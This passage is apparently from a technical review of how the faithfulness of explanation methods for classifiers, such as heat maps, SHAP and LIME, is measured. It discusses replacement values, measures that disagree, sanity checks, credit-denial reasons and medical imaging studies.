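2. It removes a random selection of the parts that the heat map marks, never exceeding that share. If the limit is 10% of a 1,000-pixel image, it removes at most 100 pixels, even if the map marks 400.
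3. It records how far the accuracy falls. A companion test does the same with the unmarked parts.

This training needs to be done only once for all explanation methods, unlike ROAR's retraining. To test the measure, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a heat map from an established method, producing six versions whose correct order they knew. All the tests in the table remove marked parts of the input. A score of −1 means that a test ranked the versions correctly, and +1 means that it ranked them in exactly the reverse order.

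| Test | SmoothGrad variant, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | +0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | +0.99 | +0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no extra training | −1.00 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best, but in two of the three columns its extra training added nothing beyond removing only some of the marked parts. On a set of film-review sentences, even plain removal got the order right. It is also easier to recognise a map spoiled with noise than to choose between two good methods.

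As with ROAR, the model under test is no longer the classifier that people use, and further training may have changed what it relies on. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes how to avoid this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, on texts with some words masked and then deploying that same model as the classifier. Performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets. However, an auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot change how it was trained.

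Transformers also allow attention masking, which removes part of an input without needing a replacement value. A transformer splits its input into words or image patches and updates each one with a weighted average of information from the others, using attention weights that add up to 1. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first sets its weight to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4, so nothing from the masked patch reaches the rest of the network. Dropping the patch from the input, as the heat-map method TIS does, has much the same effect.

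Attention masking works only on whole patches, and convolutional networks have no equivalent. A transformer trained only on complete images may also react badly to missing patches. Masking also changes how the remaining patches exchange information, so a change in the score reflects both this effect and the lost evidence. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate the two effects in language models by perturbing the words once with the attention weights free to change and once with the weights frozen at their original values.

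### Averaging and equal amounts of information

If no replacement value is clearly right, one can use several. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages its results over black, a uniform grey and a blurred copy of the image. This triples the computation, but prevents a method from winning only because one replacement happens to favour it. All three replacements are unnatural, however, so averaging can't remove a fault that they share. Averaging can also hide how much the choice matters. In one comparison of two methods, the average lead was 0.018, but the separate leads were 0.006 with black, 0.006 with grey and 0.040 with blur. It is better to report the separate results too.

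Huang and Chan examine a different source of unfairness: some tests remove more of the input for one method than for another. In the measure they studied, each word is kept with a probability equal to its importance value. A method that gives every word a high value therefore keeps more of the text, so the language model's output stays closer to the original. On film reviews, random importance values kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, while DeepLIFT, an established method, kept 20 words and scored only 0.087.

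Their correction raises every importance value to the same power, chosen so that the average matches a target. For instance, values of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37, and their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, average 0.53. The words keep the same ranking by importance, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. The researchers repeat this for 19 targets with 15 random samples each, so each measure uses 285 perturbed texts per input.

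After the correction, random values came last on the film reviews for both language models tested. But in the companion test, which removes important words instead of keeping them, random values still averaged better than three of the eight methods on one model and two of the eight on the other. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their perturbed inputs may still be unlike natural text, so equalising the amount of information does not solve the out-of-distribution problem.

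### When the measure becomes the target

These faults matter more when someone trains an explainer to do well on the measure. Deletion and insertion depend on how an image's parts are ranked, and a ranking changes in jumps, so both are hard to optimise with ordinary training. Two methods from 2026 use a smooth approximation of the ranking instead. AHA, by Schinagl and colleagues, is a network trained to draw heat maps that lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area. Ra-NEM, by Møller and colleagues, trains a similar network by repeatedly keeping a random number of top-ranked pixels and rewarding a high score.

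Such a network may learn to find the pixels whose removal does the most damage, whether or not they contain evidence. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier's architecture, so they remove whole squares of varying size and position and penalise isolated bright spots in the map.

They compared AHA with TIS and MDA, using a vision transformer as the classifier. MDA is an earlier method that optimises the curves separately for each image. Higher values are better throughout.

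| Test | TIS | MDA | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, MDA's own settings | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.716 |
| Insertion minus deletion, average of three replacement values | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| ROAD, least important first minus most important first | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.555 |
| MAS, which also takes the size of the importance values into account | 0.230 | 0.497 | 0.471 |

MDA beats TIS under its own settings and on MAS, but loses to it in the other two rows. AHA leads TIS by 0.151 in the first row but by only 0.012 on ROAD, and is behind it on the average of three replacement values. The rows use different scales, and the second uses more images, so the order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps. AHA can also run three extra training steps on each image, which raises its result in the second row to 0.527, ahead of TIS. Some of the gain therefore remains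 when the test changes, but much less than the first row suggests.

Schinagl and colleagues also used an AHA network trained to explain one vision transformer to produce maps for a different one. These maps scored 0.650 under MDA's settings, better than the 0.624 that MDA achieved when optimised for the correct classifier. They find this plausible because accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence. It could also mean that a map gets most of its score for outlining the object, in which case the score would be weak evidence of what the particular classifier relies on.

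To test a case where the classifier used something else, they added a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and retrained the classifier, but left AHA as it was. AHA's first map showed the usual features of the class and missed the circle. As AHA took extra steps using the retrained classifier's responses, the map moved towards the circle. This is only an illustration, but it supports optimising on each image and shows that a fast map from a trained explainer can be out of date.

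Ra-NEM had the highest insertion-minus-deletion score on three of four classifiers, including ResNet50, where it scored 0.607 and RISE scored 0.568. On the fourth, VGG16, it came fifth with 0.395, while RISE scored 0.532. Its lead over RISE on ConvNeXt also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. The lead was 0.199 with zeros but only 0.063 with blur.

Møller and colleagues argue that if researchers accept these curves as a measure of faithfulness, it is more principled to optimise them directly than to invent a heuristic and hope it does well. An optimised map is also a useful benchmark. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.468 in the usual test and RISE scored 0.253, which shows that rankings much better than RISE's existed. The argument depends on accepting the measure, though, and Schinagl and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as proxies that are sensitive to the replacement value.

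A good score on the measure used in training mostly shows that the training worked. A fairer test replaces the removed parts with something the explainer was not trained on. Møller and colleagues trained a version of Ra-NEM with only random noise as the replacement and tested it with zeros and blur. It scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained on all three. Ra-NEM is therefore unlikely to have learned only the peculiarities of one replacement, though it could still have learned where any unnatural patch most disrupts the classifier.

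## Do the measures of faithfulness agree with one another?

After settling on a replacement value, a researcher still has to choose a measure, and that choice can also determine which method ranks highest. The problem extends beyond heat maps to explanations written in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures for such explanations disagreed on about 48% of the questions in one dataset, averaged over four language models.

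It is hard to tell which measure is right, because nobody knows the correct heat map for a neural network. Researchers have therefore either tested whether a measure gives consistent results or built special cases in which they know the correct explanation.

### Consistency tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed tests from psychology that check whether several raters agree about the same people. They treated each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 as a rater of four explanation methods and an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the classifier. The measures were AOPC, with either the most or the least important pixels removed first, and the correlation computed by removing one pixel at a time.

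To find out whether a measure ranked the methods in the same order on every image, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the most important pixels first, and this fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The one-pixel correlation never got above 0.18.

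A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the measure is flawed, since one method may really be more faithful for pictures of frogs and another for pictures of trucks. But when alpha is low, a method's average result is little help in deciding whether to trust its map of a particular image.

Gradient × input had the best AOPC when pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP did when they were replaced with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector did best, although its maps cannot be faithful to a classifier it never uses. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this is because edge-like maps give low importance to large flat areas, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information. They tested only one network on one image dataset, and they present the results as proof that such measures *can* be unreliable.

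*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tests called MetaQuantus. Like Klotz and colleagues' test, it checks whether a measure stays steady under slight disturbances to the input or the network and reacts to severe ones. In MetaQuantus, a disturbance is severe if it changes the classification. The overall score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1.

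On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a forerunner of AOPC that changes one pixel at a time, scored 0.698, and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. One of the four numbers is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after a slight disturbance to the input or the network. For faithfulness correlation, this share was 0.34 for one kind of disturbance and 0.33 for the other. The researchers ranked only three methods, so shuffling the ranks at random would also leave a third of them in place on average.

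Hedström and colleagues stress that a high score shows only that a measure is consistent. They also tested a measure of a map's complexity, which depends only on how spread out the importance values are. It scored 0.562, higher than faithfulness correlation, even though it doesn't measure whether the map matches the classifier.

### Do insertion and deletion contradict each other?

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) compared eight explanation methods on photographs from ImageNet. For each method, they calculated the correlation between insertion and deletion scores across the images, reversing scales where necessary so that higher was always better. The correlations ranged from −0.72 to −0.64. They concluded that the two measures are based on opposite notions of a good explanation.

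A simpler possible cause of these correlations is that the classifier's score for some photographs stays high through almost any damage. Such a photograph gets a good insertion result and a bad deletion result with any heat map, even a random one, so the correlation could be negative without the measures disagreeing about any explanation. The same caution applies to correlations that Tomsett and colleagues calculated across images.

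Comparing the methods' averages avoids this problem because every method explained the same photographs. Two of the methods in the table, AdaSISE and TAME, are new here. Both build their maps from patterns detected inside the network.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 |
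| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |

Insertion and deletion still disagree here, with a rank correlation of −0.62 across the eight methods. ROAD, like deletion, removes the most important pixels first, and it differs mainly in how it fills the gaps. Yet its ranking of the methods correlates at 0.90 with insertion's and −0.33 with deletion's. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the values that replace the removed pixels, rather than from a difference between parts the classifier needs and parts that are enough for it. Eight methods are too few to make these correlations precise.

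Vandersmissen and Oramas found that ROAD and deletion correlate strongly across images, at 0.70 to 0.93. They see this as a reason to consider using deletion instead of ROAD, since it is faster, but the averages in the table are evidence against doing so.

The texture of a heat map also affects its scores. Blurring SmoothGrad's speckled maps raised their insertion area from 0.387 to 0.565 and improved their ROAD result from 0.447 to 0.185, but made deletion slightly worse. For integrated gradients, blurring made deletion much worse, raising the area from 0.059 to 0.134.

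### Tests with a known answer

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, made explanations worse by known amounts. They used a logistic regression on synthetic tabular data, for which multiplying each feature's weight by its value gives a correct explanation. They then shuffled a growing share of these explanations among the records. A sound measure's score should worsen steadily as that share grows.

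Only one of the three measures, the ablation curve, changed steadily as more explanations were put in the wrong place. It tracks the model's performance as the researcher perturbs features in order of importance. The prediction gap on important features moved up and down, and bottleneck distance hardly changed until half of the explanations were in the wrong place. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of other sets and ranks the most typical set highest, so if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably rank a bad one highest.

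On four public datasets, Barr and colleagues found "little consensus" between the measures. Bottleneck distance doesn't test faithfulness directly, so its disagreement with the others is not very surprising. The prediction gap is unstable, which is more worrying. On a dataset of spam e-mails, it ranked one variant of integrated gradients best when the researchers perturbed up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41. With one kind of noise, it ranked random explanations above one of the variants.

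Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four measures on decision trees, whose reasoning anyone can read. They used two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. The trees predicted a number calculated from the count of each shape in an image. A tree reaches its output by checking the brightness of one pixel after another, so the explanation for each image marked the pixels the tree had checked and weighted them by "impurity", a measure of how well a check sorts the training images.

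| Measure | Perfect result, according to the researchers | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Correlation, one region at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

The researchers reasoned that these explanations were perfectly faithful, so any error had to come from the measure. They concluded that current measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

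The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a faithful map need not get a perfect score. For the scan with two spots, even the best possible heat map had a correlation of 0.77 and an infidelity above zero. AOPC is an average fall in the output, so its highest possible value depends on the image. An image with one circle and no other shapes has a correct output of 0.5, so its AOPC could reach 1 only if removing pixels lowered the tree's output below −0.5.

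The explanations are also open to question. They correctly list the pixels that the tree checked, but impurity describes the training data, so there is no reason to expect it to predict how far the output falls when a pixel changes. And if the tree checks whether a pixel is bright and that pixel is already black, replacing it with black changes nothing, even though the tree used the pixel.

The comparison between backgrounds is better evidence because the same procedure produced the explanations both times, yet faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to out-of-distribution inputs, since a black patch stands out more against a texture.

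They also point to a difficulty for medical classifiers, which often have only two classes. If one class is a catch-all, such as "no disease found", an image in that class usually stays there whichever part is removed, so tests based on removal have almost no change to measure.

### Replacing the network's parameters

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check on explanation methods that replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redraws the heat map after each step. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change. The check requires neither a correct heat map nor a replacement value.

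Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed. It produces sharp maps by discarding negative gradients during the backward pass. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. The outline remains visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input image.

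A related check is to train a second network on randomly shuffled labels and compare its maps with the original network's. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot explain the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

The checks can rule out a method for tasks such as detecting whether a network uses the snow behind a wolf, because a map that doesn't depend on what the network learned can't reveal that. Passing them proves much less, because a program that used the network's parameters to seed a random pattern would pass easily, and so would a method that marked the least important pixels as the most important.

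Whether a method fails a sanity check depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed on these images, and its maps marked the right object. When a picture has only one object, a map may have little else to highlight, whichever network it comes from. The modified checks gave no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. Hedström and colleagues cite several other groups that found confounding factors in the original check.

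### Different claims about the same explanation

Shanklin and colleagues argue that conflicting results do not have to mean that a measure is faulty. They write eight published measures in a common form:

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which changed inputs to compare with the original, ℓ is the rule for judging the classifier's response to each one, and A combines the judgements into a single number. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both use the fall in the classifier's score as ℓ, but comprehensiveness removes one set of parts, while AOPC removes a series of progressively larger sets. For infidelity, ℓ is the squared difference between the predicted and actual falls.

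People might disagree about measures because they have different ideas of faithfulness, read different claims into an explanation, or use instruments with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the eight measures differ mainly in the claim they test. Each checks its claim against the classifier's scores.

They construct a classifier with four features and a score of 20 to show that different claims alone can produce contradictions. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The table compares three heat maps of this classifier and counts the two features with the highest values in each map as marked.

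| Importance values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does best on one measure. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the score drops from 20 to 1 if only the two features it marks remain. The example has no random error and no out-of-distribution inputs, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

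### A credit notice that names the wrong reasons

The same choice matters in practice when a lender has to state its principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses a form of SHAP to divide the difference between their scores among the applicant's factors, and the lender gives the factors with the largest shares as its reasons.

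Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four risk factors. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share of the score | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
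| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

SHAP splits the joint effect equally, as it did for the classifier that needed both snow and pine trees. So a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score more. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

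The points are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Suppose the applicant's probability of default is 0.88 and the lender refuses anyone above 0.20. Correcting the record of credit use would lower the probability to 0.12, and the lender would accept the applicant. Correcting the late payments would lower it only to 0.27, and the lender would still refuse.

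The notice is still accurate about how SHAP divides the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the bank's procedure always picks the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation among notices of the same length. An auditor using that measure would find the notice as faithful as possible, while one correcting a single factor at a time would prefer the other two reasons.

Correcting one factor at a time doesn't always work either. If two problems were each enough for a penalty, it would miss both, just as occlusion missed the two spots in the scan. The US rules require accurate reasons but don't require the lender to explain how each factor affected the decision, so they don't settle how to divide a joint effect. The aim of helping applicants find errors and improve their applications is a reason to name credit use here.

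One method in the rules' official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues take this as support for a reference profile close to the threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but the bank illustrated the procedure with a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every factor.

### Unreliable measures or different claims?

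Shanklin and colleagues quote the verdict of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues and call it "sobering", but they do not re-examine the experiment. Better measures would help if the current ones are unreliable, but not if they test different claims, in which case whoever uses an explanation has to decide which claim matters. The four-feature example proves that measures can disagree because they test different claims, but it does not show how often this explains disagreements in real studies.

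One way to separate the two is to keep the claim fixed and vary only details that should not matter. When Tomsett and colleagues changed the replacement colour, AOPC's results correlated with its earlier results at only 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method. People reading a heat map do not mean to make a claim about average colours rather than random ones, so this looks like measurement error. This is less clear for a lender's reference profile, where changing the reference changes the question. Shanklin and colleagues accept that varying such choices can either reveal measurement error or change the question.

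Another way is to test how often each measure rates the more faithful of two explanations as better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) calls this probability "diagnosticity". According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), the study found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than other measures. But the less faithful explanations were random, and a measure can do well on those without being able to choose between two reasonable explanations.

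A stricter experiment would use a classifier whose input has so few parts that researchers can calculate its score for every combination of them, and would train it on inputs with missing parts so that every combination is familiar. Researchers could then work out the best map for each claim and check whether it also scores best on the measure meant to test that claim. If the top map on sufficiency showed the parts that are enough for the prediction, and the top map on comprehensiveness showed the parts the classifier depends on, the disagreement between the two measures would be legitimate. A measure would be unreliable for any claim if a different map scored best on it, or if its top map changed with the replacement colour.

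## Which explanation methods report their own fidelity?

A doctor who views a heat map sees only what the explanation method displays, which may include one fidelity figure or none. The doctor cannot choose between measures such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Some methods calculate a fidelity figure for each explanation. CLEAR, for example, predicted the change in glucose that would flip one patient's diabetes diagnosis and reported an error of 0.37 for that change. Other methods, such as SHAP, guarantee a property by construction. SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. For methods such as Grad-CAM, any fidelity figure has to come from outside tests, which researchers usually ran on other images and often on another classifier.

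An outside test measures a method's average fidelity, which may be a poor guide to any single explanation. For example, a rejected applicant who gets a counterfactual from LORE can't tell from the method's average fidelity whether the suggested change would alter the decision. Someone would have to run the classifier on the changed application to find out. A guarantee applies to every explanation, but it may concern a property the user cares little about.

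### What the user sees

| Method | What comes with an explanation | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TREPAN and other surrogate trees | The tree; studies report how often it agrees with the classifier overall | Where the disagreements are |
| LIME | Weights; the Python version calculates R² but does not normally display it, while the R version shows the fit in its plots | The error for any particular change |
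| SHAP | Contributions that add up to the score minus the baseline; no fidelity figure | How the score responds when only some features are present |
| Anchors | A rule with its precision and coverage | What the classifier does outside the rule |
| LORE | A rule and counterfactual rules; the paper reports average fidelity | Whether this input's counterfactual really changes the decision |
| CLEAR | The predicted and actual flip for each feature, and the error | Errors for changes to several features at once |
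| CLEAR Image | Predicted and actual scores for its counterfactuals, and the errors | The effect of other contrast images, and of anything outside the segments |
| Grad-CAM | A heat map; no fidelity figure | How much the score depends on the highlighted region |
| Integrated gradients | Contributions that add up to the score minus the baseline, apart from a numerical error that one can check | The effect of removing one part |
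| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Relevance values that add up to the output; no fidelity figure | The effect of removing one part |
| Plain counterfactual search | A changed input and the class it receives | What any other change would do |

Anchors probably reports the figures that are easiest to understand. White and d'Avila Garcez give the example of a rule that the classifier will predict an income below $50,000 if someone has never married and is under 28. The rule has a precision of 97% and a coverage of 15%, so the user learns how reliable it is and that it does not apply to 85% of inputs.

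Plain counterfactual search needs no fidelity figure for its single claim, that a particular change to the input changes the classifier's output, because the search has already run the classifier on the changed input. But this claim covers very little of the classifier's behaviour, as the example of Mr Jones's loan application showed.

### Contributions that add up

Sarpong and Commey use the term "completeness" for SHAP's guarantee about the total. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation have it too. Grad-CAM doesn't have it at the pixel level, and LIME has it only if it weights the altered copies as SHAP does.

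Completeness is a weak requirement. In the scan with two spots, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when both spots disappear. A map that assigns the whole 0.8 drop to quarter C is complete, even though C contains only ordinary tissue and removing it never changes the score. SHAP could not produce this map, because it also guarantees a value of zero for any feature that never affects the score.

For integrated gradients, adding up the values is a useful check on the arithmetic, because the total should equal the change in the score from the baseline to the input. The method averages the gradient along a path between the two and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For *f(x) = x²*, the gradient is 2*x*, and its average between 0 and 1 is 1, which matches the rise in the score from 0 to 1. A computer approximates this average with a limited number of steps. With four steps, using the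 gradients at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the average is 0.75, so a quarter of the rise is missing. With 200 steps, the average is 0.995. A large gap therefore means that more steps are needed, but a small one doesn't show that the values predict what happens when part of the input is removed.

Checking the total of Kernel SHAP's contributions doesn't reveal whether the individual estimates are good. The method's regression forces the total to be right, even if it has sampled too few combinations of features to estimate each contribution well.

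### Does LIME really give no fidelity statistics?

In *Predicting recovery following stroke* (2024), White, Saranti and colleagues used CLEAR Image to find the brain regions that mattered most to a network predicting language problems after a stroke. They wrote that CLEAR Image provides fidelity statistics "unlike Grad-CAM or LIME". The original CLEAR paper said in 2019 that LIME does not measure its own fidelity, and White and colleagues said the same of all the methods they compared with CLEAR Image.

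Grad-CAM does not report its own fidelity. It calculates its map from gradients inside the network and never runs the classifier on an altered image, so it makes no prediction to check against the classifier's output.

LIME runs the classifier on altered copies of the input and fits a regression to the scores. According to the documentation of its Python package, lime, the fitting function returns the intercept, the weights, an R² and a "local prediction", which is the regression's score for the original input. R² measures how well the regression fits the classifier's scores on the altered copies. The difference between the local prediction and the classifier's score is the error at the input being explained. Both R² and this error are fidelity statistics in the ordinary sense.

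Users are unlikely to see these measures of fit, however. The package can present an explanation as a list of weights, a bar chart or a web page, and the documentation does not mention R² for any of these. The package can print the local prediction, but this option is off by default. For a classifier, the web page shows the classifier's probabilities alongside the weights, which could mislead users because the equation the weights come from may give a different score. For images, the user gets a picture with up to five patches marked by default, and no measure of fit.

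The R version of LIME reports its fidelity more openly. All its plots now show the fit so that the user can assess the quality of the explanation, according to the release notes in *lime 0.5.3*. This change came in the first release after version 0.3.1, and version 0.4.0 was out by 8 March 2018, according to RDocumentation's *lime* (2018). Some LIME users could therefore see a fidelity statistic before the CLEAR paper appeared.

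White and d'Avila Garcez could reply that they didn't mean R², which they had considered as a remedy for LIME and rejected as misleading. Their results on the income data support them, since regressions with a high R² still misjudged many flips. So it is fair to say that LIME does not report errors in predicted flips. But the stroke study claimed more broadly that LIME provides no fidelity statistics. It defined a faithful explanation as one that correctly mimics the classifier's input-output behaviour, which is what R² measures, if imperfectly.

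The paper that introduced LIME recommends showing users an estimate of how closely an explanation fits the classifier. LIME's Python package calculates this estimate but does not normally show it.

Displaying R² would be an improvement, though for tabular data it would be less local than it sounds. By default, the package draws artificial records around the average of the training data, not around the record it is explaining, and relies on weighting to make the fit local. With 16 features, the default neighbourhood width is 0.75 × √16 = 3. White and d'Avila Garcez give LIME's weight for a record at distance *D* as

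weight = √exp(−D² / width²)

Suppose there are 16 standardised features, the record being explained has the average value for each, and the user has turned off the default sorting of values into quartiles. A typical artificial record is then at a distance of about √16 = 4, and its weight is √exp(−16/9), or 0.41. The weight is the same for any number of features, because the width grows in proportion to the typical distance. An ordinary record from anywhere in the data therefore counts about 40% as much as an exact copy of the original. R² would measure the fit over much of the dataset, and could be high even if the fit near the record was poor. The package has an option to sample around the record instead.

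### How often studies test fidelity

A study may not report fidelity even when its explanation method calculates it. The main text of the stroke study shows fidelity errors for one patient's scan but does not summarise them for the 100 predictions used to rank brain regions.

Most medical studies use methods that don't calculate fidelity, so it goes unmeasured unless the researchers test it themselves. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies published between 2022 and 2026. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. None of the studies tested whether its explanations were faithful.

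The reviewers sorted the studies by how they evaluated their explanations:

| Evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Qualitative assessment | 27 |
| Review by experts or clinicians | 12 |
| Quantitative evaluation | 8 |
| Localisation | 6 |
| Feature-importance analysis | 3 |
| Usability | 2 |
| Ablation | 2 |
| Questionnaire | 1 |

The table counts the six localisation studies separately from the eight quantitative studies, although they also produced numbers. The eight analysed, for example, how importance was distributed over the image, which describes a heat map but does not compare it with the classifier's behaviour. The reviewers did not count either of the two ablation studies as testing faithfulness, although ablation can be used to test it.

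By contrast, 56 of the 61 studies checked, mostly by eye, whether the highlighted area made anatomical sense, which tests an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the classifier.

These figures cover only one field, and only three of the studies used MRI. For three-dimensional MRI, *From Classification to Clinical Trust* (2026) says that almost no work on explanations has validated them beyond visual inspection, though it offers this as a general remark, without counting studies.

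Reviews that cover all of medical imaging don't always help, because many concentrate on how the methods work. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) compare more than 18 explanation methods, but acknowledge that they describe the methods more than they compare their performance quantitatively. They also examine five earlier reviews and credit none with a systematic comparison of evaluation metrics.

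### Can fidelity figures be pooled?

Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, tried to compare the fidelity of explanation methods by combining results from 67 studies in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology. They defined fidelity as the correlation between the importance an explanation assigns to image regions and the change in the classifier's prediction when those regions are masked. The pooled averages were 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP. Such averages would be very useful to anyone choosing a method for medical images if they were sound, but there are several reasons to distrust them.

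The inclusion criteria required fidelity metrics, stability measures *or* performance comparisons, so a study could qualify without reporting fidelity. Yet the table of fidelity results lists all 67 studies (23 in radiology, 19 in pathology and 25 in ophthalmology). It does not show how many of them reported a figure for LIME or for either of the other methods.

The figures were probably not comparable either. Singh and colleagues describe a single masking procedure, but they took their results from published papers, which they acknowledge had no standard way of measuring fidelity. LORE's figures ranged from 0.59 to 0.99, depending on where its designers compared the tree with the classifier. If one study measured LIME where agreement is high and another measured SHAP where it is low, the difference between their figures would not show which method is more faithful.

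The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Singh and colleagues report an I² above 75%, which means that over three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, such as their classifiers, images or measures. They used a statistical model that allows for such differences, but this does not make different measures comparable. LIME's confidence interval is also puzzling, because it is 0.78 to 0.84 both for all 67 studies and for the 19 pathology studies alone. More than three times as many studies should normally give a narrower interval, especially as LIME's averages in the three fields were almost identical.

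Finally, the review's results contradict each other. It reports a fidelity of 0.81 for LIME, but elsewhere only 30–40% for both LIME and SHAP. It also concludes that explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases. A correlation can't support that conclusion, because a correlation of 0.38 doesn't mean the explanation is right for 38% of patients. The pooled ranking is therefore a poor reason to prefer LIME to Grad-CAM or SHAP.

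### A checklist for authors

Studies would be easier to compare if authors reported how they produced and tested their explanations. Sarpong and Commey looked at ten earlier surveys and found that only the 2023 systematic review by Nauta and colleagues covered evaluation and failure modes in depth. None of the ten offered a reporting checklist, so in July 2026 they proposed one. It asks authors to state:

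1. the model, its training data and the exact output they are explaining, such as a probability or a raw score;
2. what counts as a feature, and any smoothing, clipping or other processing of the map before display;
3. the baseline;
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method perturbs the input;
5. the path or sampling strategy;
6. which mathematical guarantees hold and which do not;
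7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the approximation error;
8. the result of at least one sanity check, such as replacing the network's parameters;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability;
10. the known failures that could affect this use of the method.

Much of this information is easy to provide and would answer questions that the dental studies leave open. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers only methods that give each feature an importance value, so it does not apply to extracted trees, rules or counterfactuals.

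Only the ninth item would make authors publish a fidelity figure, and it is not entirely consistent. The full text requires both faithfulness and stability, but the summary table requires only a "faithfulness or stability metric". An author who followed the table could report stability alone. One of the two worked examples, about a credit-risk model, gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no measure of stability.

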